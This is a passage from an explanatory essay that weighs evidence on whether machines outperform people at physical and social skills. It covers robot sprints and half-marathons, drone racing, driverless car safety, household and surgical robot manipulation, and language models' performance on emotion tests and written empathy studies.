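Many robots also couldn't stop. The one that ran 9.39 seconds crashed into the buffer wall, and the one that ran 8.86 fell after hitting a padded barrier, with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the speed a significant milestone in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). But he thought stopping safely, noticing unexpected obstacles and recovering from mistakes were more important and more difficult. Other robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, gave today's humanoids 60 out of 100 in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), and said the other 40 points depended on stable control over long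 periods.

The records stand despite these failures. A robot that covers 100 metres in 8.64 seconds is superhuman at sprinting on a flat indoor track with a padded wall at the end. Whether it is superhuman at running more generally is much less clear, if that includes dodging a dog and stopping at a kerb.

### Drones and driverless cars

Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison because a person and a program can fly the same aircraft. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described a system called Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift raced three human champions through a course of seven gates. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion. The human pilots wore headsets showing the view from their drone's camera and had a week to practise on the course.

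Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. The researchers trained it in simulation, then used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator's errors. Most of its losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Human pilots were better at continuing after a collision because Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash.

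In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, on a course its designers did not control. It used one forward-facing camera, and a neural network sent commands straight to its motors. The result shows that a drone can beat champions outside its makers' laboratory, but not how often it would win, because a knockout gives each pilot few chances.

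Unlike racing, everyday driving is judged mainly by how rarely it leads to crashes. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared human drivers with the company's cars, which had covered 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities.

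These are large differences, although Waymo's own staff calculated them. The human baseline includes all drivers, even drunk and exhausted ones, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars are better than the most careful people. They are also almost no use for comparing deaths alone, because American drivers have slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and even average drivers would probably have had fewer than one in 56.7 million.

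A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used a tougher baseline, comparing Waymo's cars with people driving recent models, many of which have automatic braking and other safety aids. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer liability claims for injuries. This is close to the comparison Morris and colleagues recommended, and is the best evidence that a machine can outperform ordinary people at a physical task in public, around others who have not agreed to be in an experiment.

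### Motors, sensors or control

Swift probably benefited the least from its hardware. Its motors were no stronger than its opponents', and its camera supplied 30 pictures a second while theirs supplied 120. It did have a shorter delay between sensing and acting, about 40 milliseconds against an average of 220 for expert pilots. It also had an onboard motion sensor, while the pilots sat in chairs and couldn't feel their drones move. Even so, most of its success must have come from control, because reacting quickly only helps if the action is well chosen.

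Driverless cars have ordinary engines and brakes, so their advantage comes from sensors and software. They can monitor every direction at once without being distracted by a phone. Much of a good safety record comes from this consistent monitoring and from slowing down early, rather than from exceptional driving skill.

In running, by contrast, hardware may matter more than software. Lightning has legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid-cooling system, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The roboticist Alan Fern thought the half-marathon reflected the state of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any scientific advance. Races between copies of the same robot give his view some support. Three teams ran Lightning in the 400-metre final and finished within 0.63 seconds of one another, all more than a second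 behind Tiangong Ultra, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). If the teams wrote their own control software, the hardware mattered more than the programming. But they may all have started from Honor's software, and then the similar times would be little evidence either way.

Control software clearly contributed to the robots' performance. According to *Autonomous athletes* (2026), Tiangong Ultra's developers gave it better joints and a lighter body, but they also changed how it steers, from following lane lines to using a map. A smaller robot from the same developers won its 400-metre race with its hands held up near its face. The engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but training the control policy in simulation produced this posture instead. The posture avoids a hardware weakness, because swinging the arms quickly overheats the shoulder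 motors.

A second Honor robot, which a person steered by remote control, finished the half-marathon in 48:19, more than two minutes ahead of the autonomous winner. The organisers gave the title to the slower robot because their scoring favoured autonomy. The race was not a controlled test of steering, and Lightning's fall must have slowed it, but the result suggests that people were still at least as good as machines at choosing a path along a road. Motors and automatic balance made both robots faster than Kiplimo, the human record holder.

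Ace is somewhere in between, and Sony AI's account of its improvement doesn't separate the causes. Before the 2026 matches, the engineers fitted stronger motors to two joints, removed over 4 kilograms from the base and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. They also roughly doubled the size of the policy, improved the simulator and rewarded the policy for moving to the right place early. Any of these changes could explain why Ace went from losing to professionals to beating them.

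Hirano thought top players could already use Ace for practice, which requires no handicap. A fair comparison of its control with a person's would delay Ace's reactions and limit it to two cameras at head height, instead of the twelve that view the table from several sides at once. The humanoids that played table tennis at the Games could not compete under these conditions, because they had no cameras of their own. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that they relied entirely on ten cameras mounted around the table.

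Sprinting can't be adjusted in the same way, because a human runner can't use a robot's electric legs. The closest equivalent would be to limit the robot's joints to human strength and speed. If the robot still won, it would have a better way of running, which athletes might want to copy.

### Which view the results support

Moravec's evolutionary argument fits this evidence poorly. Running is a very old skill, yet in a single year robots went from falling over at the start of a half-marathon to beating the human record. Goldberg's version still fits, because he already accepted that simulation works well for walking and flying. Brooks's version also fits, because it concerns hands and touch.

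The results fit best with the view that feedback decides the order in which machines overtake people. Races and rallies are easy to score and fairly easy to simulate. Machines struggled where the simulation was poor or the training had left something out, such as very fast smashes, recovery from a collision, or another robot holding out a baton. Because this explanation comes after the results, they support it less than a successful forecast would. Driverless cars also fit less neatly, because city streets are neither fixed nor easy to simulate. Waymo made up for this with years of real driving, which suggests that meeting fewer of the conditions makes progress slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

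None of these machines needed general intelligence. Ace's policy has about 4.5 million adjustable numbers, while large language models have many billions, and it can only hit a ball. Physical skill can therefore arrive well before general intelligence. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who argue that a general intelligence could produce such skills, not that only a general intelligence could. Here, human engineers produced them. Ace's success also doesn't support the view that some excellence depends on being human, since Ace benefited from having no feelings for its opponents to read.

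The most useful next experiment for Ace would be a long series of rematches against the same professionals, with 200 milliseconds added to its reaction time. If Ace still won, its control would be better than theirs. If it lost badly, its fast reactions had been compensating for weaker anticipation. The relay may be the better test of the four views, because it is as easy to score as a sprint but also requires robots to coordinate and pass an object while moving. If teams practise it on real tracks and their times fall as quickly as the sprint times did, clear scoring and repeated trials can make up for an imperfect simulator. If robots are running 100 metres in seven seconds in a few years but still dropping the baton, Brooks and Goldberg will have the better explanation.

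## Whether robots can handle objects in unfamiliar places

A relay baton is among the easiest objects to handle because it is rigid, light and always the same shape. A home contains thousands of objects, many of them soft or fragile, and their locations vary from home to home. Robots have become much better at handling household objects since 2024, mainly because of robot foundation models, but they still fail far more often than people do, especially in unfamiliar rooms.

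### From camera images to motor commands

A typical robot foundation model is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its two main parts. One is an open language model from Google with four billion adjustable numbers, and the other is a smaller "action expert" with 860 million, which generates the movements. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains how the system carries out an instruction:

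1. A planning program breaks the task into short steps, such as "open the drawer".
2. An image generator produces a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the step.
3. The model receives this picture, the step in words, recent camera images, and labels for the speed and quality the user wants.
4. The action expert produces the next movements, and the cycle repeats with new camera images.

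An earlier model from the company took about 100 milliseconds to predict the next 50 movements, according to The Robot Report. Another layer of software converted these into commands for a particular robot's joints, within limits on force and speed.

The labels also let developers train robots on many recordings that they would otherwise throw away. A recording of a clumsy attempt would normally teach a robot to be clumsy, but developers can label it as slow or low in quality and then ask the trained model for fast, high-quality work.

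The robot maker Figure splits its *Helix* model into a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction and a fast part that updates the motor commands 200 times a second. In its successor, Helix 02, the fast part receives images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the position of the robot's body. It controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers.

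Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for each task by training it further on recordings of that task. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whose household challenges Brooks cited, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that this takes hundreds of remote-controlled demonstrations. Some developers then add human corrections and let the robot practise. Physical Intelligence said this doubled the rate at which its robots did jobs such as putting the filter into an espresso machine.

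### Why touching things is harder than avoiding them

Yann Rivière and Jean-Stanislas Denain assessed robots' abilities for the research group Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). They point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Contact with an object can also introduce new errors. A plug that meets its socket at a slight angle may tilt in the gripper, and the robot then has to correct for the tilt as well as the original error.

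Soft objects are even harder to handle because they have no fixed shape. A cable, for example, twists and sags while a robot carries it. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of a towel's shape brittle and unreliable. Figure's software instead goes directly from images to movements.

Robots also have difficulty when they can't see what they're working on. Inside a desktop computer, for example, cables run through narrow gaps, and the robot's own hand can block its view of the socket. People do much of this work by feel.

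Holson had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots had none. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips and the object deforming, and the model can infer the forces from that. This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument about touch, but the method only works when the contact is visible to a camera. Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot without good touch sensors could find keys in a pocket.

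### Robots' abilities at the start of 2026

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks on a scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". For each task they considered the best robot available, whatever its shape. Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects:

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
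| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate over an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in new homes, but often not on the first try |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits in lab | Works on exposed sockets; no attempt inside a case |
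| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | 83% success at threading shoelaces, five times slower than a person |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots do different parts |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws |
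| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Sandwiches and omelettes, but no pasta or salad |

The evidence varies in quality. The warehouse number comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought the true reliability might be as high as 99.9%. The package-sorting number comes from Figure's own demonstration, though the company released the full hour uncut.

Most of the robots were three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than it seems, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person does less than seven hours of human work, and one ten times slower does two, so in a workplace the longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. The argument is stronger for homes, where few people would mind if the laundry took all afternoon.

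They consider transfer the main bottleneck, and the most impressive results support this view. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, but it folded only napkins. In a BMW factory, one of Figure's humanoids moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the robot.

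Warehouse robots handle thousands of types of object, so variety alone doesn't make robots fail. But picking up an item is one short action, in a place that engineers designed around the robot. In a stranger's kitchen, a robot has to deal with varied objects combined with an unfamiliar layout and a long sequence of actions.

### The Robot Olympics

Holson called his 15 challenges the Humanoid Olympic Games and demonstrated them himself. He expected robots to take a year or 18 months to complete the hardest, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months.

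Its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and made 72% of the possible progress. If a success counts as full progress, the failed attempts averaged about 40%.

These results are little guide to how well the robots would work in unfamiliar places. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the developers had trained it on those particular locks. Holson thinks the same robots might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. In his view, each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Even so, he has cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

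### How small errors add up

Long tasks punish small error rates. If a task has 20 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent, then the chance of finishing is the success rate of one step multiplied by itself 20 times:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A robot that looks nearly perfect in a short video can therefore fail most of the time at clearing a table. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of finished tasks.

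A robot is more likely to finish a task if it can notice a mistake and try again. With one retry, a step that works 95% of the time fails only when both attempts fail, or one time in 400. The chance of completing all 20 steps then rises from 36% to 95%. Learning to recover may therefore be a quicker way to become reliable than learning to be more precise, but it doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass or burning the onions.

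### Robots in other people's homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that an earlier model, π0.5, could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. A year later the company tested π0.7 on a new task, cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, for which nobody had recorded a demonstration. The robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those instructions to train the planning program so that the robot could do the task without a coach.

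Researchers searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of robots closing air fryers and some footage of a different robot arm. *π0.7* (2026), the technical paper on the model, accepts that the model may be "remixing" skills it already had. The paper argues that remixing is what matters in practice, since a user could ask for a new task without anyone collecting data for it. That is reasonable, though a robot that recombines old skills will still fail when a task requires a movement unlike any in its training.

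In a larger test in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* describes the rules. The robots had learned the three tasks elsewhere. Figure collected no data in these homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots. A tidying attempt succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

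The model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure had pretrained it on a large dataset of human behaviour. An otherwise identical model without this pretraining succeeded only 9% of the time. None of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, so the improvement probably didn't come only from examples of people doing those tasks. However, the weaker model had no pretraining at all, so the comparison doesn't show that recordings of people are better than recordings of robots.

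If the tidying attempts succeeded at the overall rate of 56%, with 14 toys each, the robot would have handled about 96% of individual toys correctly. To finish 95% of rooms, it would need to handle about 99.6% correctly, failing on one toy in 270 instead of one in 25. It was also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration. But it recovered from a failed grasp by trying again from another angle.

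Figure chose the tasks and ran the test itself, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. However, a 56% success rate in 30 new homes is hard to explain without some transfer between places. The test doesn't show whether the robots can do new tasks, because Figure tested only tasks they had already learned. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots still failed about 88% of the time across a broader range of household tasks.

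Companies that sell robots to the public plan for these failures. The robotics company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, and its owners will be able to book a remote human expert for jobs the robot can't do alone. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. At a commercial laundry, a robot using a Physical Intelligence model worked without human help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). That is useful in a business with staff nearby, but a robot that needed help in an empty house might have to wait until someone came home.

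### Surgery

In 2025 Kim, Chen and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* a robot that performed part of an operation by itself, even though soft, slippery tissue seems especially hard for robots to handle. One program in their system, SRT-H, chooses the next step and puts it into words, and a second program, trained on demonstrations, carries it out. The robot did the stage of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. It completed all 17 steps on each of the eight pig gallbladders in the test, without human intervention.

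Eight successes are encouraging but too few to show that a surgical robot is safe. A robot that succeeded only 69% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all eight attempts. The organs were also outside the body, where they don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

The result is less surprising given how much surgeons control. They arrange the view and use the same instruments every time, so a gallbladder operation is in some ways more predictable than a stranger's bedroom. Surgical data is scarcer, however, and several projects have tried to make up for this. *SurgVIL* (2026) trains surgical robots on open-source videos of operations, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) tries to work with less data. Other projects give the robot a smaller role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots that manage the thread while a human surgeon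 stitches, and concluded that such help was feasible.

### Beans, lids and cables in Beijing

The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026, where robots broke human sprint records, also included 21 events based on jobs. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (闫, 2026) describes one in which a robot picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the timer dial. Eight events focused on dexterity, and robots had to open lids, connect cables, assemble power tools, unpack boxes and pick up beans with tweezers.

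Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, points out that the rules show which abilities were more advanced. Runners had to be autonomous, but in the job events teams could steer their robots by remote control, generally for half credit. A sensible team would choose autonomy only if its robot was more than half as likely to succeed alone as with an operator. For example, if an operator could move the beans 90% of the time, a robot that succeeded 45% of the time on its own would earn the same average score.

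The organisers therefore seem to have expected many robots to need help with jobs a ten-year-old could do. Permission to use remote control isn't a perfect guide to difficulty, though, since the rules also allowed it in kickboxing, weightlifting and jumping.

### What superhuman handling would look like

People rarely fail to put a cup in a cupboard, so a robot could hardly beat them by succeeding more often. It would have to be faster, break fewer cups or work for longer. At harder tasks, such as stitching an artery or repairing a watch, robots have more room to outperform even the best professionals.

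Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers, may be the closest to superhuman so far. Rivière and Denain say it appears to work faster than people, but they don't compare it with the best human workers. Somebody also has to bring it to the right container.

Physical Intelligence directly compared π0.7 with expert robot operators at folding T-shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model had no recordings of those arms folding laundry, and the operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at controlling robots, had never used the arms for this task. The model succeeded as often as the operators did, which shows that it can adapt to a new body about as well as an expert operator can. The operators would presumably have done far better with their own hands.

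The evidence so far fits two of the four views fairly well. As Goldberg and Brooks expected, handling objects has lagged well behind running, and behind the mathematics that AI systems now do. But robots are improving at it faster than many roboticists predicted, and they have improved without human-like touch at some tasks that seemed to need it most. Figure's robot has touch sensors in its fingertips, so we can't tell from its results in the 30 homes whether cameras alone would have been enough.

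The view that feedback and data decide the order explains more of the details. Robots are most reliable where the setting is fixed and the same action repeats thousands of times, and broad pretraining helped them most clearly in new homes. Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of human data and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish the job, so this result doesn't show how much data a reliable robot would need.

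The view that general intelligence brings every other skill with it has less support. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that language models controlled a robot arm far better through a specialised robot model than directly. The best language models were fairly good at supervising the robot model and noticing when a planned action would fail. But together, the two did slightly worse than the robot model alone on tasks it could already do, and better only on tasks it couldn't. Binder's answer that today's systems are not close to AGI applies here too, because a system that was close could design a better robot model instead of supervising an existing one.

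### A test that could settle the matter

A convincing test would take place in homes the developers had never seen, with objects and tasks that an outside group kept secret until the day of the test. The robot would get one spoken instruction and no other help, and nobody would tidy up between attempts. An experienced housekeeper would do the same tasks in the same homes, and the examiners would record times and breakages for both.

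Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time would take about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. That is expensive, because each attempt ties up a real robot and someone has to set up the scene.

Outside testing already exists on a smaller scale. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a community-run service that compares robot models in pairs and ranks them the way chess players are ranked. The rankings show which model is better, but not how close either is to a person. They are also open to manipulation because volunteers judge the pairs. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up to judge often didn't finish their assigned comparisons. A test against people would therefore need examiners who have no robot in the contest.

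## Whether AI understands and responds to emotion better than people

Comforting someone requires knowing what upsets people, noticing distress even when it is hidden, and saying something that helps. Language models now answer written questions about emotion better than most people, and observers prefer their written sympathy to that of trained volunteers. The models are less good at recognizing how the person they are interacting with feels, and there is much less evidence on whether their help lasts.

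### Questions about emotion

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original trials.

The University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* gives a typical test question. A colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is getting the credit. Test-takers choose the most effective reaction for Michael: arguing with the colleague, talking to his superior, silently resenting the colleague, or stealing an idea back. The right answer is talking to his superior.

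The designers of a test have to decide what counts as right, because nobody can check an answer like this the way they would check a sum. For one of the five tests they asked experts, and for the others they relied mainly on psychological theory, such as the theory that people feel relief when something unpleasant ends. Some other tests use consensus, counting the most popular answer as right. A machine could never beat the crowd on such a test, because any disagreement with the crowd would count as a mistake.

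| Test | What test-takers choose | Basis for the right answers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The best action for someone in difficulty | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone feels, or what caused it | Theory of what causes each emotion | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions in a story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
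| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Two helpful thoughts when upset at work | Theory of helpful and harmful coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to treat an upset colleague or client | Theory of managing conflict | 75% | 45% |

Each human sample had between 112 and 200 people, mostly students in their early twenties. The models beat these groups by a wide margin, but the scores don't show how the models would compare with therapists.

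Memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the models' lead. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since anyone can download the questions for three of the tests. But they led by 30 points on the Geneva regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, and by only 18 points on two of the downloadable tests. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests. The 467 people who took an original test and its new version found the two about equally hard overall, although ChatGPT-4's version of one test was so easy that people got 93% right.

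It is less clear what a high score means for a machine. Psychologists value these tests partly because people who know more about emotions tend to get on better with others, for example by coming across as warmer and more competent in conflicts at work. A language model can learn the right answers from psychology books, including the theories the test designers used to set them. Its score shows it knows what usually helps, but not that it would notice when someone needs help. But people often behave worse than they know they should, especially when tired or angry. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have this problem, so the tests could understate its advantage in daily life.

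Tests of theory of mind have a similar weakness. In one common type, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker has to predict what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. The language model GPT-3.5 could do this. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and the model still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

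Altering the stories in a test can also show that a model scored well by habitually giving the same answer. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. Llama 2 seemed better than people at understanding faux pas, such as insulting curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. But it tended to answer that the speaker hadn't known, even when the story was altered to imply that the speaker had.

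These were early models, and Schlegel and colleagues cite evidence that newer ones do better on standard stories about false beliefs. A current model would probably take the transparent bag into account. Even so, an altered story is a better test than a famous one, because the model can't succeed by repeating the usual answer.

### Reading people

In a written test, somebody has already described the tears. A machine that watches people has to notice them for itself.

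*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2025) tested how well people's ratings of short videos could be predicted from the internal representations of more than 350 AI models. The 250 three-second videos showed people doing everyday things together, and at least ten people rated each one on questions such as how large the scene was and whether the people in it were communicating. The researchers fitted the predictions on 200 videos and tested them on the other 50.

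Many vision models predicted the size of the scene about as well as the raters agreed with one another. They did much worse at predicting whether people were communicating or acting together. Language models did better on most of the social ratings, but they worked from captions written by people. The researchers did not ask a chatbot about the videos, and most of the models they tested process still images. They also scored the models against human ratings, so no model could have outperformed people.

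The missing information may be fairly simple. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) described each video with 12 numbers giving the 3D positions and facing directions of two people. These numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as the positions of 45 points on each body, which had beaten most of the vision models. Adding the 12 numbers made 92% of the models better at predicting whether people were communicating. Developers could probably close this gap without a breakthrough, though boredom is much harder to measure than the direction someone is facing.

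Some models have scored above the human benchmark at recognising emotions in still photographs of eyes. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models on recordings that contained only gestures or only a voice. The best model recognised 47% of the emotions in voices, about the same as people (45%). It recognised 71% of the emotions in gestures, compared with 77% for people.

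The average for gestures combines very different results for positive and negative emotions. The best model recognised 85% of positive gestures, compared with 76% for people, but only 59% of negative ones, compared with 77% for people. It often mistook sadness for disgust, and none of the three models ever recognised the gesture for "hurt". This is a serious weakness in a machine meant to comfort people, because it is most likely to misread those who most need comfort. Google has released newer models since the experiment, so the gap may be smaller now.

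Girard and colleagues tested whether 26 models could tell if two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other, a question with a definite answer. All 96 pairs were playing the same conversation game, with questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic didn't reveal which pairs knew each other. About 90 people judged each type of clip.

| What the judges received | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model |
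|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 50% | 51% | 56% |
| Sound | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Sound and video | 61% | 72% | 67% |

When judging from transcripts whether two people were strangers or knew each other, neither people nor models did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With sound, the best model did better than the average person and about as well as the majority vote. Adding video helped people but not the best model. That model was also strongly biased toward answering "strangers". With video, it identified 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, while people did about equally well on both. The result is still impressive for a machine, but picking the best of several models after the test slightly overstates it. Only three models did reliably better than chance.

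Conversation also requires good timing. *SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded group conversations at 200 moments and asked 11 models whether a particular person should speak next. The best model was right 65.5% of the time. Always answering yes would have scored 64%, and a rule that waited for a half-second pause scored 63.5%. GPT-4o wrote the best replies when it did speak, but it missed about 70% of the moments when it should have spoken.

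The ranking is unreliable because the models did not all receive the same information. The Gemini models got pictures without sound, and GPT-4o got a transcript instead of the sound. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether a model could keep up with a live conversation, but one that is barely better than a rule about pauses is unlikely to do so.

The best models are about as good as an ordinary person at some kinds of emotion reading from short recordings, and worse at others. None of these experiments compared them with professionals. Models do better on written tests than on recordings, which fits the view that AI improves first where there is more data, because people have written a great deal about feelings but have labelled few recordings with what the people in them felt. It also fits Moravec's evolutionary argument, since people were reading faces and bodies long before anyone could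 write.

### Writing a sympathetic reply

Experimenters have mostly tested machines' responses by asking people to compare written replies. In an early experiment, described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), health professionals compared physicians' answers to medical questions on an online forum with ChatGPT's, without knowing who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, and the physicians were presumably answering questions in between their other work.

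Crisis-line volunteers are a tougher comparison because they are trained to comfort people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people that compared replies by GPT-4 and by humans. In the third experiment, GPT-4 and five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line responded to ten short accounts of good or bad experiences. The 247 raters gave GPT-4's replies an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers' replies 3.47. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Raters in a later experiment also found its replies more understanding, validating and caring.

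This is good evidence that GPT-4 writes a more sympathetic paragraph than a typical volunteer, but weaker evidence that it is better at the volunteers' job. On the telephone, volunteers can ask questions, stay silent, and hear whether the caller is calming down. A further comparison found the volunteers' written replies no more compassionate than those of ordinary people chosen for writing well. The test therefore probably misses much of what crisis training teaches, such as how to keep a suicidal caller on the line. The raters were also onlookers rather than people in distress.

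Other researchers have asked the recipients themselves. In one study that Wenger and colleagues describe, people wrote about a difficult situation in their lives and got a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made them feel more heard and understood, but any reply had less of this effect when it was labeled as AI-written. When all the labels were accurate, both kinds of reply made people feel equally heard and understood.

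The label effect is a change in how people rate the same reply when they think a machine wrote it. In an experiment with 1,050 people, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that advice seemed more empathic when labeled "human" than when labeled "AI". The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, which means a random rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. Advice labeled "human + AI" did no better than advice labeled "AI".

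The penalty for replies known to come from AI does not always cancel the machine's lead. In the experiment with crisis volunteers, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points when raters didn't know who had written the replies and by 0.38 when they did. This is evidence against the claim that people always find a machine's sympathy worthless once they know its source, but it doesn't affect the argument that real empathy requires feeling.

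People still tend to choose a human over an AI when they can, as Wenger and colleagues found in four studies that let participants choose between accurately labelled replies from each. Yet when participants chose the AI's replies, they rated them higher and thought they had taken more effort. The effort ratings count against Perry's suggestion that people value human empathy for the effort behind it. But people who already liked AI may have supplied more of the AI ratings, which would make its replies look better than they were.

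Onlookers rated single written replies from AI above those from average people and some trained volunteers. AI's advantage was smaller when readers knew whether AI or a person had written the reply, and none of these experiments compared AI with the best human counsellors.

### Help that lasts for weeks

One of the best trials of emotional support from AI over weeks, rather than in a single message, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In the study, published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among the users with depression, and users in all three groups improved more than people on the waiting list.

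This trial shows that a chatbot can probably help people with real symptoms, which the experiments on single replies could not show. But the control group was on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any attention at all or from expecting to improve. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a therapist. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot that nobody is watching.

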